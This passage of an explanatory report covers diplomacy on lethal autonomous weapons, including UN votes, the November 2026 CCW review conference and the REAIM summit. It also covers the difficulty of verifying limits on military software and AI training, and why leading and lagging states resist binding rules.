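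India voted against the first resolution, arguing that a binding treaty was premature and that the subject belonged in the CCW. India was not among the five countries that voted against the resolution in 2026. No EU member voted against it in either 2023 or 2026, and Austria has led the effort from the start.

A broader resolution on military AI passed the same committee in November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier, but its delegation now saw the resolution as a step towards "a global governance regime". The text mainly invited states to discuss the subject for three days.

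### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW is a framework to which members add separate protocols on particular weapons, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. In September 2026, an expert group that had been working on autonomous weapons for years agreed on a text that defines them. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. More than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's work, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

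The definition covers weapons that identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. A drone that follows a lorry its pilot has marked is therefore not an autonomous weapon, so the rules would not apply to most of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine. They would probably cover Russia's later V2Us. The Molniya attack in Zaporizhzhia would be a harder case, because people chose the petrol station and software apparently chose what to hit there.

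Under the text, states should also limit where, for how long and against what such weapons operate, and be able to stop them where feasible. 日本時事新聞 reports the Red Cross's complaint that the text contains no agreed prohibitions. The Red Cross wants to ban weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and weapons that target people. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was dropped during drafting.

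The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with this text.

| | Result | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Proposal by seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision | Document of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

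The seven were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes these states, a majority of the membership, more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Russia maintained that existing law already covers such weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents of binding rules.

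Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority then gave way during the last night, first dropping the word "protocol". By about two in the morning it was asking only to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly rejected both terms. At half past three "negotiate" became "elaborate", and the prohibitions were dropped. The Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions allowing any negotiations. Løvold wants a treaty and is angry about the result, but the published decision fits his account.

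The expert group will next meet on 1 March 2027, and its 2028 report will recommend whether the document should be binding. Because the group also works by consensus, Russia or the United States can block that recommendation. The outcome, which the Swiss chair called a "significant step forward", is a small step that allows the group to write a full document instead of a list of elements for one.

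### The summit in A Coruña

Governments that want less formal agreements have used the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 endorsed its 20 non-binding principles, such as keeping humans responsible for AI weapons and testing the systems properly. The endorsers included France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, India or Russia. About 60 countries, including the United States, had backed the previous summit's document in 2024.

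Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would be safer if all accepted limits, but none wants to be the only one that keeps to them.

### Why software is hard to verify

Nuclear treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors can count. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year until it broke down. It expired in February 2026.

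An autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one can be physically identical. The difference may be a line of code that determines whether the drone waits for an operator's approval. Even if an inspector read that code, soldiers could load a different version hours later. Armies are unlikely to show it anyway, because an enemy who learned from the code how a drone recognises a tank could also learn how to fool the drone.

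Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists, suggested a partial solution in 2013. An army would record the video and the operator's commands for every attack and keep them secret. It would immediately give a treaty organisation a hash, a short code calculated from the recording. If the organisation later questioned an attack, the army would hand over the recording, and any change made since the attack would produce a different hash. The method can expose later tampering, but not a recording that was false from the start. It also works only if soldiers under fire have the equipment and patience to use it.

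Limits on training large models would be easier to check, because training takes thousands of chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would declare its training runs, and inspectors would examine some chips and repeat small parts of the calculation to see whether the snapshots matched. If a secret run used 1% of a country's declared chips, a random check of 300 would include at least one chip from that run about 95% of the time. The check would not cover chips that the country had not declared, and the smuggling of chips into China suggests that a hidden stock is quite possible.

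Such a treaty would mainly bind the United States and China. It would do nothing about cheap autonomous drones such as the V2U.

### Why leaders and laggards refuse

The leading state has the simplest reason to refuse limits, because they would take away an advantage it expects to keep. Washington also argues that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians and that non-binding rules are easier to update as technology changes. The second argument is reasonable, but states can abandon non-binding rules as easily as they can update them.

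A country that lags in AI may oppose limits because it fears they would make its inferiority permanent. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and barred everyone else from acquiring them. Russia has another reason to oppose limits, because cheap autonomous drones are one of the few kinds of military AI in which it is among the leaders. An American promise not to exploit the United States' lead would not reassure Moscow much, because of the commitment problem Powell describes, and a treaty without verification does not solve that problem.

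Pakistan, which has fewer resources than India, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013. It told the Geneva conference that the convention's credibility would depend on the decision. A country that expects to lose an arms race has good reason to support a treaty that would stop it, provided the treaty also binds its rival.

States that want binding rules could negotiate them outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia could not block such a treaty, but it could refuse to join. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently left the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack and Russia never accepted the ban. They would probably be reluctant to give up autonomous drones under a treaty that Russia had not joined.
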